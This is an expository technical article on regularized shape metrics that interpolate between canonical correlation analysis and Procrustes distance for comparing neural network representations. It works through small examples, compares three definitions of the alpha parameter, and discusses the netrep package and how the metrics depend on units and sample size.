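# Regularized shape metrics between canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance

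## The two distances and why they disagree

Regularized shape metrics are a family of distances between the internal representations of neural networks. A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through successive layers of simple units called neurons to produce an output. Each neuron responds to an input with a number called its activation, and the activations across a layer form that layer's representation of the input. Researchers compare representations to learn whether two networks process the same inputs in the same way when they have different random starting weights, different architectures or, in neuroscience, different locations in a brain.

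Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list more than thirty measures for comparing neural networks. Two of the oldest are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, and Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto another and measures the difference that remains. They can give very different results for the same pair of networks because they differ in how they treat directions in which the activity varies only a little. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, joined the two methods into one family with a single parameter, alpha, that runs from 0 (CCA) to 1 (Procrustes).

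### The representation matrix

A representation matrix X contains the activations of one layer of a network, with a row for each of m inputs and a column for each of n neurons. A second network, given the same m inputs, yields a second matrix Y.

Each row of X belongs to the same image as the corresponding row of Y. The columns are neurons, which come in an arbitrary order within a layer, so neuron 12 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 of the other. In the simplest case, given by Williams and colleagues, Y is just X with its columns shuffled. The two networks are then the same for any practical purpose, yet X − Y is almost never zero. Two networks may also spread the same information over different mixtures of neurons, in which case no reordering of the columns will make X and Y match.

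Networks with a common starting point can also have this problem. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from the same random seed. They varied only the amount of noise added to the training images and recorded one layer's responses to 10,000 test images. When they rotated the representations onto each other before measuring, the distances followed the noise level in an orderly way, but without the rotation they did not.

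Before any comparison one also centres each matrix, by subtracting from every column its mean. A neuron that is a constant amount more active on all inputs then makes no difference. From here on X and Y are centred, and both have n columns. (Networks of unequal width are not a serious obstacle for Procrustes distance. One can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.)

### Singular values, and an example

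The singular value decomposition splits a representation matrix into three parts:

X = U S V'

where the prime marks a transpose. Picture the rows of X as a cloud of m points in a space with one axis per neuron. The columns of V are the principal directions of the cloud, each one a mixture of neurons. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s1, s2, ..., in descending order, which give the spread of the cloud along each direction. Their squares are the eigenvalues of X'X and are proportional to the variance in each direction. The columns of U, each of length one and all at right angles to each other, record where every input falls along each direction once the size of the spread is taken out.

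V describes which neurons carry each direction, S describes how strongly they carry it, and U describes which inputs differ along it. Both distances use U and ignore V, but only Procrustes distance also uses S.

The rest of this discussion uses a small example in which two networks, A and B, have two neurons each and see four images.

| Image | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
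|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat by day, facing left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat by night, facing right | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Truck by day, facing right | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Truck by night, facing left | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Every column has mean zero. The first neuron separates cats from trucks in both networks. The second separates day from night in A and left from right in B, and over these four images the two distinctions have a correlation of exactly zero. The columns have lengths 3 and 1, so both networks have singular values (3, 1). They share their first direction exactly and have unrelated second directions. (Here each direction coincides with a single neuron, which keeps the arithmetic short. Rotating either network's activations would hide this and change neither distance.)

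### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the smallest gap that remains between the two clouds after one rotates or reflects one of them as favourably as possible:

d(X, Y) = the minimum of ||X − YQ|| over all orthogonal matrices Q

An orthogonal matrix satisfies Q'Q = I and represents a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The classical theory of shape excludes reflections, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) explain in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that they should be allowed here because relabelling neurons can require one.

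The minimum has a closed form, which Peter Schönemann found in the 1960s. Expanding the square gives

||X − YQ||² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2 trace(X'YQ)

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. Let the singular value decomposition of X'Y be G T H', with singular values t1, t2, ... on the diagonal of T. The trace then equals t1 z1 + t2 z2 + ..., where z1, z2, ... are the diagonal entries of Z = H'QG. Z is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity. That happens at Q = HG', and the maximum is simply the sum of the singular values of X'Y. (Anyone writing code from Williams and colleagues should follow their proof here and not the statement of their lemma, which prints the two factors in the reverse order.)

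The Euclidean form of the distance is therefore

d² = ||X||² + ||Y||² − 2(t1 + t2 + ...)

The Procrustes distance is in the units of the activations, so a single value is hard to interpret. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports Procrustes distances from 632 to 1471 and notes that they mean little without a scale. The natural scale is the largest value the distance can take, the square root of ||X||² + ||Y||², which it reaches when X'Y is zero. For the image classifier ResNet-152, this maximum averaged 2599.

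The angular form avoids the difficulty by dividing out the overall size of each matrix:

cosine of the angle = (t1 + t2 + ...) / (||X|| ||Y||)

The angular distance is the arccosine of this number. Since singular values are never negative, the angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees. The same Q solves both problems. If one first scales X and Y to norm 1, each form can be computed from the other, because the cosine equals 1 − d²/2.

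For networks A and B, X'Y is diagonal with entries 9 and 0, and ||X||² = ||Y||² = 10. The Euclidean distance is √(10 + 10 − 18), or about 1.41, out of a maximum of 4.47. The cosine is 9/10, which gives an angle of 25.8 degrees. In this case, the cosine equals the share of the variance that lies in the direction the networks have in common.

### CCA as Procrustes distance after whitening

CCA instead finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y whose correlation across the inputs is as high as possible. It then finds a second pair with the highest correlation among sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has n pairs. The n correlations, each between 0 and 1, are the canonical correlations, and their average is a common similarity score. In the example, the first pair is the cat-or-truck neuron in each network, with correlation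 1. The second pair is the day-or-night neuron in one network and the left-or-right neuron in the other, with correlation 0, so the average is 0.5.

Nothing in this description mentions a rotation. The link to Procrustes distance runs through whitening, a linear transformation that gives every direction of a representation the same variance and leaves the directions uncorrelated. One whitens X by multiplying it on the right by the inverse square root of X'X. (The usual covariance also divides by the number of inputs, but that factor cancels in an angle.) The singular value decomposition shows the effect at once:

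X (X'X)^(−1/2) = U S V' · V S^(−1) V' = U V'

Every singular value is now 1. This step requires all of them to start above zero, because no rescaling can give unit spread to a direction that has none.

Whitening is not unique. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare five common procedures and show that any two whitening matrices for the same data differ only by a rotation. The version above, known as ZCA whitening, changes the data least. PCA whitening drops the final V' and returns U. The choice does not matter here, because the Procrustes step searches over all rotations.

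Now apply Procrustes alignment to two whitened matrices. The solution needs the singular values of the product of the first, transposed, with the second, and these equal the singular values of Ux'Uy, where Ux and Uy are the U parts of X and Y. Williams and colleagues show, by a change of variables in the CCA problem, that these numbers are exactly the canonical correlations. A whitened matrix with n columns has norm equal to the square root of n, so the denominator in the angular formula is n, and

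angular distance after whitening = arccosine of the mean canonical correlation

CCA thus amounts to whitening the data and then computing the angular Procrustes distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) had already described the general principle that any index unchanged by rotations also becomes unchanged by invertible linear maps if the columns of each matrix are orthonormalized first. The principle extends to nonlinear CCA, in which trained encoders first transform the data. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) proves that the normalized objective takes the same value on the encoders and on their whitened versions.

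In the example, whitening turns the singular values (3, 1) into (1, 1), which raises the day-or-night direction's share of the variance in A from a tenth to a half. The sum of canonical correlations is 1 and the denominator is 2, so the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. CCA now measures the share of directions that the networks have in common, rather than the share of variance.

### What each distance leaves out

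Procrustes distance does not change when one rotates or reflects either representation. Its angular form also does not change when one multiplies a whole representation by a positive constant. Centring adds shifts by a constant vector to the list. (Klabunde and colleagues define both forms without centring, so in their table of properties a shift does count.)

CCA is far more permissive than Procrustes distance because it is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the neurons, even one that stretches only one direction a thousandfold. The argument for this invariance is that the next layer of the network could undo the map. If a layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X by XA and W by A^(−1)W leaves the output the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) did this to a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. All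 predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each input's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all distinct members of the two lists) of 0.72 between the lists before and after, or roughly eight neighbours in common out of ten. On this view, a geometry that can change this much without affecting the output is a poor thing to measure.

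Kornblith and colleagues accept that a next layer could compensate for any stretching, but they dispute that a similarity measure should therefore ignore it, because training may not find the compensating weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, at least in the linear case, so the variance along a direction affects what a network learns from it. They also object that a CCA-type index gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their high-variance directions or only in their low-variance ones.

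If A and B in the example instead shared the second direction and had unrelated first directions, CCA would still give an angle of 60 degrees. But the Procrustes cosine would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of 84.3 degrees.

Procrustes distance also has an awkward case. Tripling the activation of network A's second neuron changes the singular values to (3, 3). The new network separates the same images along the same directions, and CCA puts it at distance zero from A. The Procrustes cosine between the two is 12/√180, or 0.894, which is an angle of 26.6 degrees. Procrustes distance therefore puts A slightly farther from a rescaled copy of itself than from B, which cannot distinguish day from night.

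Earlier methods tried to reduce the influence of small directions on CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest directions before computing correlations, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance. A small direction therefore either counts fully or not at all. In the example, a 99 percent threshold keeps both directions and gives 0.5, whereas a 90 percent threshold drops the second and makes the networks appear identical. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead weights each canonical correlation by how much of the original activity it accounts for, which gives 0.75 in the example, between the two SVCCA results. However, the weights come from only one of the two networks, so the score from X to Y generally differs from the score from Y to X.

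### What makes a distance a metric

That asymmetry matters because much of the use of these distances lies in comparing hundreds or thousands of networks at once. A metric is a distance that meets three conditions:

- The distance between X and Y is zero exactly when the two are equivalent, meaning that one of the transformations the distance leaves out turns one into the other.
- The distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X.
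- The distance from X to Y never exceeds the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y, for any third representation Z. This is the triangle inequality.

Clustering relies on the third condition because it ensures that two networks close to a third are also close to each other, so all three can reasonably share a cluster. Nearest-neighbour search relies on it because the distances to one reference network then limit all the other distances, so an algorithm can skip most of the comparisons.

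Both angles in the example, 25.8 and 60 degrees, come from distances that meet all three conditions for a metric, so the definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They differ only because the distances weight the second direction differently. Procrustes distance gives it a weight of a tenth, its share of the variance, while canonical correlation analysis gives it a half because it is one of two directions. Partial whitening moves the singular values closer together without making them equal, which gives the second direction a weight between a tenth and a half. Alpha sets that weight, so choosing alpha means deciding how much the second direction should count.

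## Computing the distance for a given alpha

To compute a regularized shape metric, one partly whitens each representation and then finds the angle between the two after the best rotation. Alpha enters only in the whitening. Williams and colleagues define the distance by these steps:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Give both matrices the same number of columns, n. One can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, or reduce both with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of largest variance.
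3. Partly whiten each matrix: Xw = X (alpha·I + (1 − alpha)(X'X)^(−1/2)), and likewise Yw from Y.
4. Find the singular values t1, t2, ... of Xw'Yw.
5. Divide their sum by ||Xw|| ||Yw||, which gives a cosine between 0 and 1.
6. Take the arccosine.

At alpha = 1, the bracket in step 3 is the identity matrix, so the result is the Procrustes distance. At alpha = 0, it fully whitens the data, which gives CCA.

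The listed steps do not compute a rotation because the singular values in step 4 already account for the best one. Computing the rotation is necessary only for plotting the aligned data or testing the alignment on new inputs.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) gives the same sequence, except that it divides X'X by the number of inputs m before taking the inverse square root. This changes the distance at every alpha strictly between 0 and 1. The next section explains why.

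### What alpha does to the singular values

The singular value decomposition X = U S V' shows what step 3 does. As in full whitening, the inverse square root is V S^(−1) V'. The identity matrix equals VV', so the whole bracket equals V (alpha·I + (1 − alpha)S^(−1)) V'. Multiplying X by it gives

Xw = U (alpha·S + (1 − alpha)·I) V'

U and V come through unchanged, and each singular value s becomes

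w = alpha·s + (1 − alpha)

This is the mixing rule, a weighted mean of s and 1. (The supplement to the same paper uses a different formula, the ridge rule, and a comment in the authors' code suggests a third, the power rule. The next section compares them.)

The rule keeps the singular values in order and multiplies the gap between any two of them by alpha. It leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged and moves the others towards 1, and none ends up below 1 − alpha.

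That floor has a large effect in wide layers. Suppose a layer has one direction with singular value 3 and a hundred with singular value 0.01. The hundred small directions account for about 0.1 percent of the variance. At alpha = 0.5, the large value becomes 2 and the small ones become 0.505, so the small directions account for 86 percent. Even at alpha = 0.9, they account for 13 percent. For a layer like this, alpha = 0.5 is far from halfway between CCA and Procrustes distance.

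### The cosine as a weighted average

The singular values also give a simple way to read the final cosine. Suppose that two networks have the same singular values, and that their principal directions match one to one: direction i of X has correlation c_i with direction i of Y and zero correlation with all the others. (Flipping the sign of a direction changes nothing, so take every c_i as zero or positive.) Then Ux'Uy is a diagonal matrix with entries c_i. Writing W for the diagonal matrix of the values w_i, we have

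Xw'Yw = Vx W (Ux'Uy) W Vy'

The middle part is diagonal with entries w_i² c_i, and these are the singular values that step 4 needs. Both norms equal the square root of w1² + w2² + ..., so

cosine = (w1² c1 + w2² c2 + ...) / (w1² + w2² + ...)

The cosine is the average correlation between matched directions, weighted by each direction's variance after partial whitening. The weights are the original variances at alpha = 1 and are all equal at alpha = 0.

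Networks A and B from the previous section meet both conditions, with singular values (3, 1) and correlations (1, 0). At alpha = 0.5 the singular values become (2, 1) and the weights (4, 1), so the cosine is 4/5 and the angle 36.9 degrees.

| Alpha | w1, w2 | Share of weight on the second direction | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 60.0° |
| 0.25 | 1.5, 1 | 31% | 0.69 | 46.2° |
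| 0.5 | 2, 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 36.9° |
| 0.75 | 2.5, 1 | 14% | 0.86 | 30.5° |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 25.8° |

The angle changes unevenly with alpha. Raising alpha from 0 to 0.5 covers about two thirds of the difference between the CCA angle and the Procrustes angle.

### Where the weighted average stops being exact

Two trained networks will rarely have identical singular values. If the directions still match but Y has its own transformed values v1, v2, ..., the same derivation gives

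cosine = (w1 v1 c1 + w2 v2 c2 + ...) / √((w1² + w2² + ...)(v1² + v2² + ...))

The cosine can be below 1 even when every correlation is 1, because the distance now also depends on the difference between the two sets of singular values. An example is the copy of A with its second neuron tripled, which is slightly farther from A than B is under Procrustes distance. At alpha = 0.5, the values are (2, 1) for A and (2, 2) for the copy. The cosine is 6/√40, or 0.949, and the angle is 18.4 degrees, half the 36.9 degrees between A and B. In this example, any alpha below about 0.97 puts the copy closer to A than B is.

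The directions may also fail to match one to one. For example, suppose the first neuron of a network C responds with 2.12 to the cat by day and −2.12 to the truck by night, and the second responds with 0.71 to the truck by day and −0.71 to the cat by night. Both give 0 for the other two images. C has singular values (3, 1), like A, and a linear map turns either network into the other. However, each principal direction of C is an equal mixture of the two distinctions that A represents in separate directions, so each correlates at only 0.71 with the same-numbered direction of A.

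The weighted average of those correlations is 0.71 at every alpha. The true cosine is 0.82 at alpha = 1, 0.91 at alpha = 0.5 and 1 at alpha = 0, which gives angles of 34.4, 25.1 and 0 degrees. For networks with equal singular values, the weighted average can never exceed the true cosine. Rotating each direction of Y onto the same-numbered direction of X gives a cosine equal to the weighted average, and the best rotation gives one at least as large.

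So for most real pairs of networks, the formula only helps interpret the distance, which should itself be computed from the singular values in step 4.

### Networks of unequal width

Step 2 can use either PCA or zero-padding, and the choice can change the resulting distance. Williams and colleagues used PCA on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, reducing each region to its 100 largest principal components and leaving out regions with fewer than 100 recorded neurons. PCA helps here because it discards directions with very little variance before whitening can enlarge them.

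The disadvantage, as Lange and colleagues point out, is that PCA breaks the invariance that full whitening should provide. A linear map can enlarge one direction and shrink another, which can change the directions PCA keeps. When PCA reduces network A to one dimension, it keeps the cat-or-truck direction. If we first make the second neuron four times as active, PCA keeps the day-or-night direction instead. At alpha = 0 the distance between A and this rescaled copy should be zero, but after the reduction it is 90 degrees.

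Zero-padding loses no information, but it adds columns with no variance, and (X'X)^(−1/2) does not exist when X has such columns. Leaving out the padding avoids the problem. Harvey and colleagues show that the Procrustes formulas work unchanged when X'Y is rectangular, and Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, recommend the unpadded version as the more elegant definition. Without padding, one whitens each network at its own width and takes the singular values of the rectangular product in step 4.

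A large difference in width still affects the distance. If a layer with 10 neurons and a layer with 1,000 are both fully whitened, their norms are √10 and √1000, and at most ten canonical correlations are above zero. The cosine therefore cannot exceed 10/√10000, or 0.1, and the angle cannot be below 84.3 degrees, even if the wide layer contains an exact copy of the narrow one. In that case, conventional CCA would give a similarity of 1 because it averages over only the ten correlations.

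Empty directions can also arise without padding. A centred matrix with m rows has at most m − 1 nonzero singular values, so X'X is singular for any layer with m or more neurons. Williams and colleagues remark that in practice one usually needs alpha above 0 for this reason. With the mixing rule, a positive alpha is not enough, because the formula still contains the inverse square root at every alpha below 1, so one also has to decide how to treat the empty directions, for instance by leaving them at zero.

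### The cost

The calculation takes on the order of mn² + n³ operations. The first term comes from forming X'X, Y'Y and X'Y, and the second from decomposing n-by-n matrices. With 10,000 images and 512 neurons, the first term is about twenty times the second. The three products are sums over inputs, so a program can compute them in batches without holding all the activations in memory. It can then apply the whitening to X'Y directly.

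Step 3 processes each network separately, so comparing all pairs among K networks takes only K whitenings, but each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs needs its own singular value decomposition. Williams and colleagues compared every pair among 2,000 image classifiers from the database NAS-Bench-101, which makes about two million pairs for each layer. Their experiments on the database took 260 core-years of computing, including pilot runs and unpublished work.

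A convolutional layer produces, for each image, an h-by-w grid of positions with c numbers (channels) at each position. Flattening the grid gives a matrix with hwc columns. Williams and colleagues suggest treating every position of every image as a separate row instead, which leaves only c columns. For an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels, this reduces the number of columns from 32,768 to 512 and the n³ term by a factor of 262,144. It also slightly changes what the distance measures, because the rotation can mix channels but can no longer rearrange positions within the image.

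When a layer has many more neurons than there are inputs, one can compute the distance with m-by-m matrices instead of n-by-n ones. Harvey and colleagues prove that the sum of the singular values of X'Y equals the trace of the square root of K^(1/2) L K^(1/2), where K = XX' and L = YY'. The same identity holds for Xw and Yw.

### The netrep package

Williams (2022) released the authors' implementation as the Python package netrep. The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference's *Keynote & Tutorial* page (2024) lists it as one of two packages for a hands-on session. The netrep documentation describes the code as still partly a work in progress.

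The class for these distances is LinearMetric, which takes alpha as an argument and uses the mixing rule. Alpha defaults to 1. The method `fit` stores the column means, the whitening matrices and the rotations, and `score` applies them and returns a distance:

```python
from netrep.metrics import LinearMetric

metric = LinearMetric(alpha=0.5, score_method="angular")
metric.fit(X, Y)
distance = metric.score(X, Y)
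```

The angular score is in radians, and for networks A and B at alpha = 0.5 it is 0.64. Since `fit` and `score` are separate, one can fit the alignment on some inputs and score it on others to get a held-out distance. The rotation is then no longer the best one for the inputs being scored, so the angle can exceed 90 degrees.

The alternative is a Euclidean score, the norm of the difference between the aligned matrices. After partial whitening, netrep also rescales each matrix to its original total variance, a step not in the list above. This has no effect on the angle, but it changes the Euclidean score. Without it, A and B would be 1.41 apart at every alpha, because they differ only in a direction with a singular value of 1, which the mixing rule does not change. With the rescaling, the score is 3.16 at alpha = 0, 2 at alpha = 0.5 and 1.41 at alpha = 1.

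To avoid dividing by zero, netrep raises every eigenvalue of X'X below 1e-7 to 1e-7 before taking the inverse square root. This limits the scaling of any direction to a factor of about 3,200. Under full whitening, a direction with a singular value of 0.0001 therefore ends at 0.32 instead of 1, and a direction with a singular value of zero stays at zero.

By default, netrep pads the narrower matrix with zeros. According to a comment in the code, padded data need alpha above 0, but the program does not enforce this. At alpha = 0, the calculation still runs because of the clipping, and the padded columns remain zero, so the angle equals the one from the rectangular formula, up to rounding.

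The Euclidean score is less reliable with padded data. When netrep calculates how much to rescale, it treats each empty direction as if whitening had given it a variance of (1 − alpha)². If network A is padded from two columns to four, the rescaled matrix keeps 91 percent of its original variance at alpha = 0.5 and half of it at alpha = 0. Whitening each network before padding it avoids this problem when computing Euclidean distances between networks of different widths.

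## Three definitions of alpha and their dependence on units

Two researchers who both set alpha to 0.5 may compute different distances, because alpha has three definitions: the mixing rule in the main text of Williams and colleagues, the ridge rule in their supplement, and the power rule in Williams's netrep code. All three give CCA at alpha = 0 and Procrustes distance at alpha = 1, but they generally disagree in between. Another problem with the mixing and ridge rules is that the distance changes with the units of the activations and the number of inputs shown to the networks.

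### The formulas

| Rule | Partly whitened matrix | A singular value s becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | X (alpha·I + (1 − alpha)(X'X)^(−1/2)) | alpha·s + (1 − alpha) |
| Ridge | X ((1 − alpha)X'X + alpha·I)^(−1/2) | s / √((1 − alpha)s² + alpha) |
| Power | X (X'X)^(−(1 − alpha)/2) | s^alpha |

The last column follows from the singular value decomposition X = U S V'. For the ridge rule, X'X equals V S² V' and the identity equals VV', so the matrix in the bracket is V ((1 − alpha)S² + alpha·I) V'. Taking its inverse square root leaves V alone and turns each diagonal entry into one over its square root. Multiplying by X then gives

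Xw = U S ((1 − alpha)S² + alpha·I)^(−1/2) V'

The power rule multiplies X on the right by V S^(−(1 − alpha)) V', which gives U S^alpha V'. As with the mixing rule, only the singular values change.

Williams and colleagues do not distinguish between their two formulas. Their main text describes the mixing rule's values as ridge-regularized canonical correlations and, for details, refers readers to the supplement, which gives the ridge rule.

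The difference is easy to see with networks A and B, whose singular values are 3 and 1. The cosine for this pair is the first direction's share of the variance after partial whitening. At alpha = 0.5:

| Rule | New singular values | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 2, 1 | 0.80 | 36.9° |
| Power | 1.73, 1 | 0.75 | 41.4° |
| Ridge | 1.34, 1 | 0.64 | 50.0° |

These figures and those below are calculated directly from the published formulas. The full range for this pair is 25.8 degrees (Procrustes) to 60 degrees (CCA), so changing only the formula shifts the result by more than a third of that range.

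### Large and small directions

The singular values 3 and 1 are too close together to show how the rules really behave. A wider range makes it clearer, again at alpha = 0.5:

| Original s | Mixing | Ridge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.414 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.407 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.0141 | 0.1 |

Under the mixing rule, singular values well below 1 end up close to the floor of 1 − alpha, while large ones stay roughly in proportion. For example, 100 and 10 differ by a factor of 10 before the transformation and 9.2 after it. A network's large directions therefore stay close to their Procrustes form, while its small ones are almost fully whitened.

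The ridge rule, by contrast, limits the size of every direction to 1/√(1 − alpha), which is 1.414 here, and all the large directions end up just below that limit. It multiplies each small direction by nearly the same factor, 1/√alpha, so they remain small and keep their relative sizes.

The power rule has no floor or ceiling. It changes a ratio r between two singular values to r^alpha, however large or small the values are. With alpha = 0.5, for example, a tenfold ratio becomes a ratio of about 3.16.

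The mixing and ridge rules change from one kind of behaviour to the other at the singular value where the two terms in the formula are equal. This value is s = (1 − alpha)/alpha for the mixing rule and s = √(alpha/(1 − alpha)) for the ridge rule, and both equal 1 at alpha = 0.5. Whether a direction counts as large or small therefore depends on how its singular value compares with a fixed number, which is why these rules depend on units.

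### Directions with almost no variance

The advice to keep alpha above 0 when the covariance matrix is close to singular works for the ridge rule but not for the mixing rule.

Take a direction with a singular value of 0.00000001, which could consist of nothing but rounding error. The ridge rule adds alpha to the quantity under the square root, so no direction can grow by more than a factor of 1/√alpha. At alpha = 0.5, this one grows to 0.000000014 and remains negligible. The mixing rule multiplies it by about 50 million and raises it to 0.5. (The power rule multiplies it by 10,000, which gives 0.0001.)

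One such direction might do little harm, but a wide layer can have hundreds. The table gives the small directions' combined share of the variance for the earlier layer with one direction of singular value 3 and a hundred with much smaller singular values.

| Transformation | Small directions at 0.01 | Small directions at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Procrustes) | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Ridge, alpha = 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.0001% |
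| Power, alpha = 0.5 | 25% | 0.3% |
| Mixing, alpha = 0.5 | 86% | 86% |

Under the mixing rule, making the small directions a hundred times smaller hardly changes their share. But if they shrink to zero, and empty directions are left at zero, their share drops from 86 percent to nothing. An arbitrarily small change in the activations can therefore shift the distance substantially. The ridge and power rules have no such jump at any alpha above 0.

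Because netrep clips small eigenvalues, it scales the rounding-error direction above to 0.000016 instead of 0.5. But a direction with a singular value of 0.001 is above the clipping threshold, so netrep scales it up to 0.5 like any other.

### Where the ridge rule comes from

The ridge rule is much older than its use on neural networks. In matrix form, ordinary CCA requires its weights Wx to satisfy Wx'X'XWx = I, and likewise for Y, so that each weighted sum of neurons has unit length. If a direction has very little variance, only enormous weights can achieve this, and the result then depends heavily on small errors in the data. The supplement by Williams and colleagues replaces the constraint by

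Wx' ((1 − alpha)X'X + alpha·I) Wx = I

so that the size of the weights counts as well as the size of their output. Large weights use up the allowance, and a faint direction can no longer reach full strength.

Williams and colleagues cite the canonical ridge, which Hrishikesh Vinod introduced in a 1976 article on the econometrics of joint production. The method adds a constant k to the diagonal of X'X, and a second constant to the diagonal of Y'Y, before solving the CCA problem. The bracket in the ridge rule equals (1 − alpha)(X'X + k·I) with k = alpha/(1 − alpha). The factor 1 − alpha cancels from the angle, so alpha = 0.5 corresponds to k = 1, and k goes from zero to infinity as alpha goes from 0 to 1.

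The ridge correlations of a network with itself are not 1. For network A at k = 1, they are s²/(s² + 1), or 0.9 and 0.5. In a step specific to the shape metric, the angular distance divides their sum by the norms of the partly whitened matrices, so every network is at distance zero from itself.

The same form appeared in brain imaging in 2012. Lorbert and Ramadge, in *Kernel Hyperalignment*, align functional MRI scans of people who watched the same film. Each person's matrix X has a row for every time point and a column for every voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They look for a matrix R for each person that brings the products XR as close together as possible, subject to

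R' (alpha·I + beta·X'X) R = I

With alpha = 1 and beta = 0, R is a rotation or reflection, and the method is ordinary hyperalignment, a Procrustes alignment of several data sets at once. With alpha close to 0 and beta = 1, it becomes a form of CCA. Lorbert and Ramadge set beta = 1 − alpha and varied alpha. This gives exactly the constraint in the supplement, and alpha runs in the same direction in both.

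They also prove an identity that is useful for very wide layers:

X (alpha·I + beta·X'X)^(−1/2) = (alpha·I + beta·XX')^(−1/2) X

The left side requires a matrix with a row and column for every voxel, which takes over 18 gigabytes of memory for 50,000 voxels. The right side requires one with a row and column for every time point. If we replace voxels with neurons and time points with inputs, we can apply the ridge rule in the same way when a layer has far more neurons than there are inputs.

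### Changing the units

Vinod's form adds the constant k to numbers in squared units of activation, so the effect of k depends on the units. Setting k = 1 is a strong correction if those numbers are around 0.01 and a trivial one if they are around 10,000. The mixing rule has the same weakness because it averages each singular value with 1.

Those units are often arbitrary. A neuroscientist can record the same responses as spike counts in windows of a tenth of a second or as spikes per second, which are ten times as large. The activations of an artificial network have no natural unit either. Many networks use neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and biases going into a layer of such neurons by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 makes the activations ten times as large without changing the network's output.

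Here are the angles between A and B at alpha = 0.5 when one rescales both networks:

| Rule | Activations divided by 10 | Original | Activations multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 54.4° | 36.9° | 27.4° |
| Ridge | 26.8° | 50.0° | 59.9° |
| Power | 41.4° | 41.4° | 41.4° |

Multiplying the data by 10 moves the mixing rule most of the way to Procrustes distance and makes the ridge rule almost identical to CCA. Dividing the data by 10 moves the mixing rule toward CCA and the ridge rule toward Procrustes distance.

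Changing the units is equivalent to changing alpha. If both networks' activations are scaled by a factor c, the mixing rule turns s into alpha·c·s + (1 − alpha). A common factor does not affect the angle, so this is equivalent to applying the mixing rule to the original data with the odds alpha/(1 − alpha) multiplied by c. By the same argument, the ridge rule's odds are divided by c². When c = 10, a nominal alpha of 0.5 acts like 0.91 in the mixing rule and 0.0099 in the ridge rule.

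Under the power rule, multiplying every singular value s by c multiplies each transformed value s^alpha by c^alpha, and this common factor cancels. No other continuous rule that applies a fixed formula to each singular value has this property, because only powers keep the ratio between two transformed values the same at every scale.

The problem is worse when only one network changes scale, because the two networks then have different effective alphas. At alpha = 0.5, the distance between network A and a copy of itself with all activations multiplied by 10 is 7.0 degrees under the mixing rule and 8.2 degrees under the ridge rule. CCA and the angular Procrustes distance both give zero.

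The effect of netrep's clipping threshold also depends on units. If the activations of A and B were 10,000 times smaller, the eigenvalues of X'X would be 0.00000009 and 0.00000001, both below the threshold. netrep would then multiply both directions by the same factor, and the angle at alpha = 0 would be 25.8 degrees, the Procrustes angle, instead of 60.

### Changing the number of inputs

The entries of X'X are sums over inputs, so they grow with the number of inputs. With 100 times as many inputs of the same kind, X'X is about 100 times as large and the singular values of X are about 10 times as large. Multiplying all activations by 10 would have the same effect in the formulas.

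Suppose we show A and B each of the four images 100 times. The networks are unchanged and the extra rows add no information, but the angle at alpha = 0.5 goes from 36.9 to 27.4 degrees under the mixing rule and from 50.0 to 59.9 degrees under the ridge rule. Unlike sampling error, which shrinks with more data, this drift continues as the number of repetitions grows. The mixing rule approaches Procrustes distance, and the ridge rule approaches CCA.

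The number of inputs can also change which networks count as similar. With four images, the mixing rule at alpha = 0.5 puts A closer to the copy of itself with a tripled second neuron (18.4 degrees) than to B (36.9 degrees). With 10,000 inputs, each image appearing 2,500 times, A is slightly closer to B (26.2 degrees) than to the copy (26.3 degrees).

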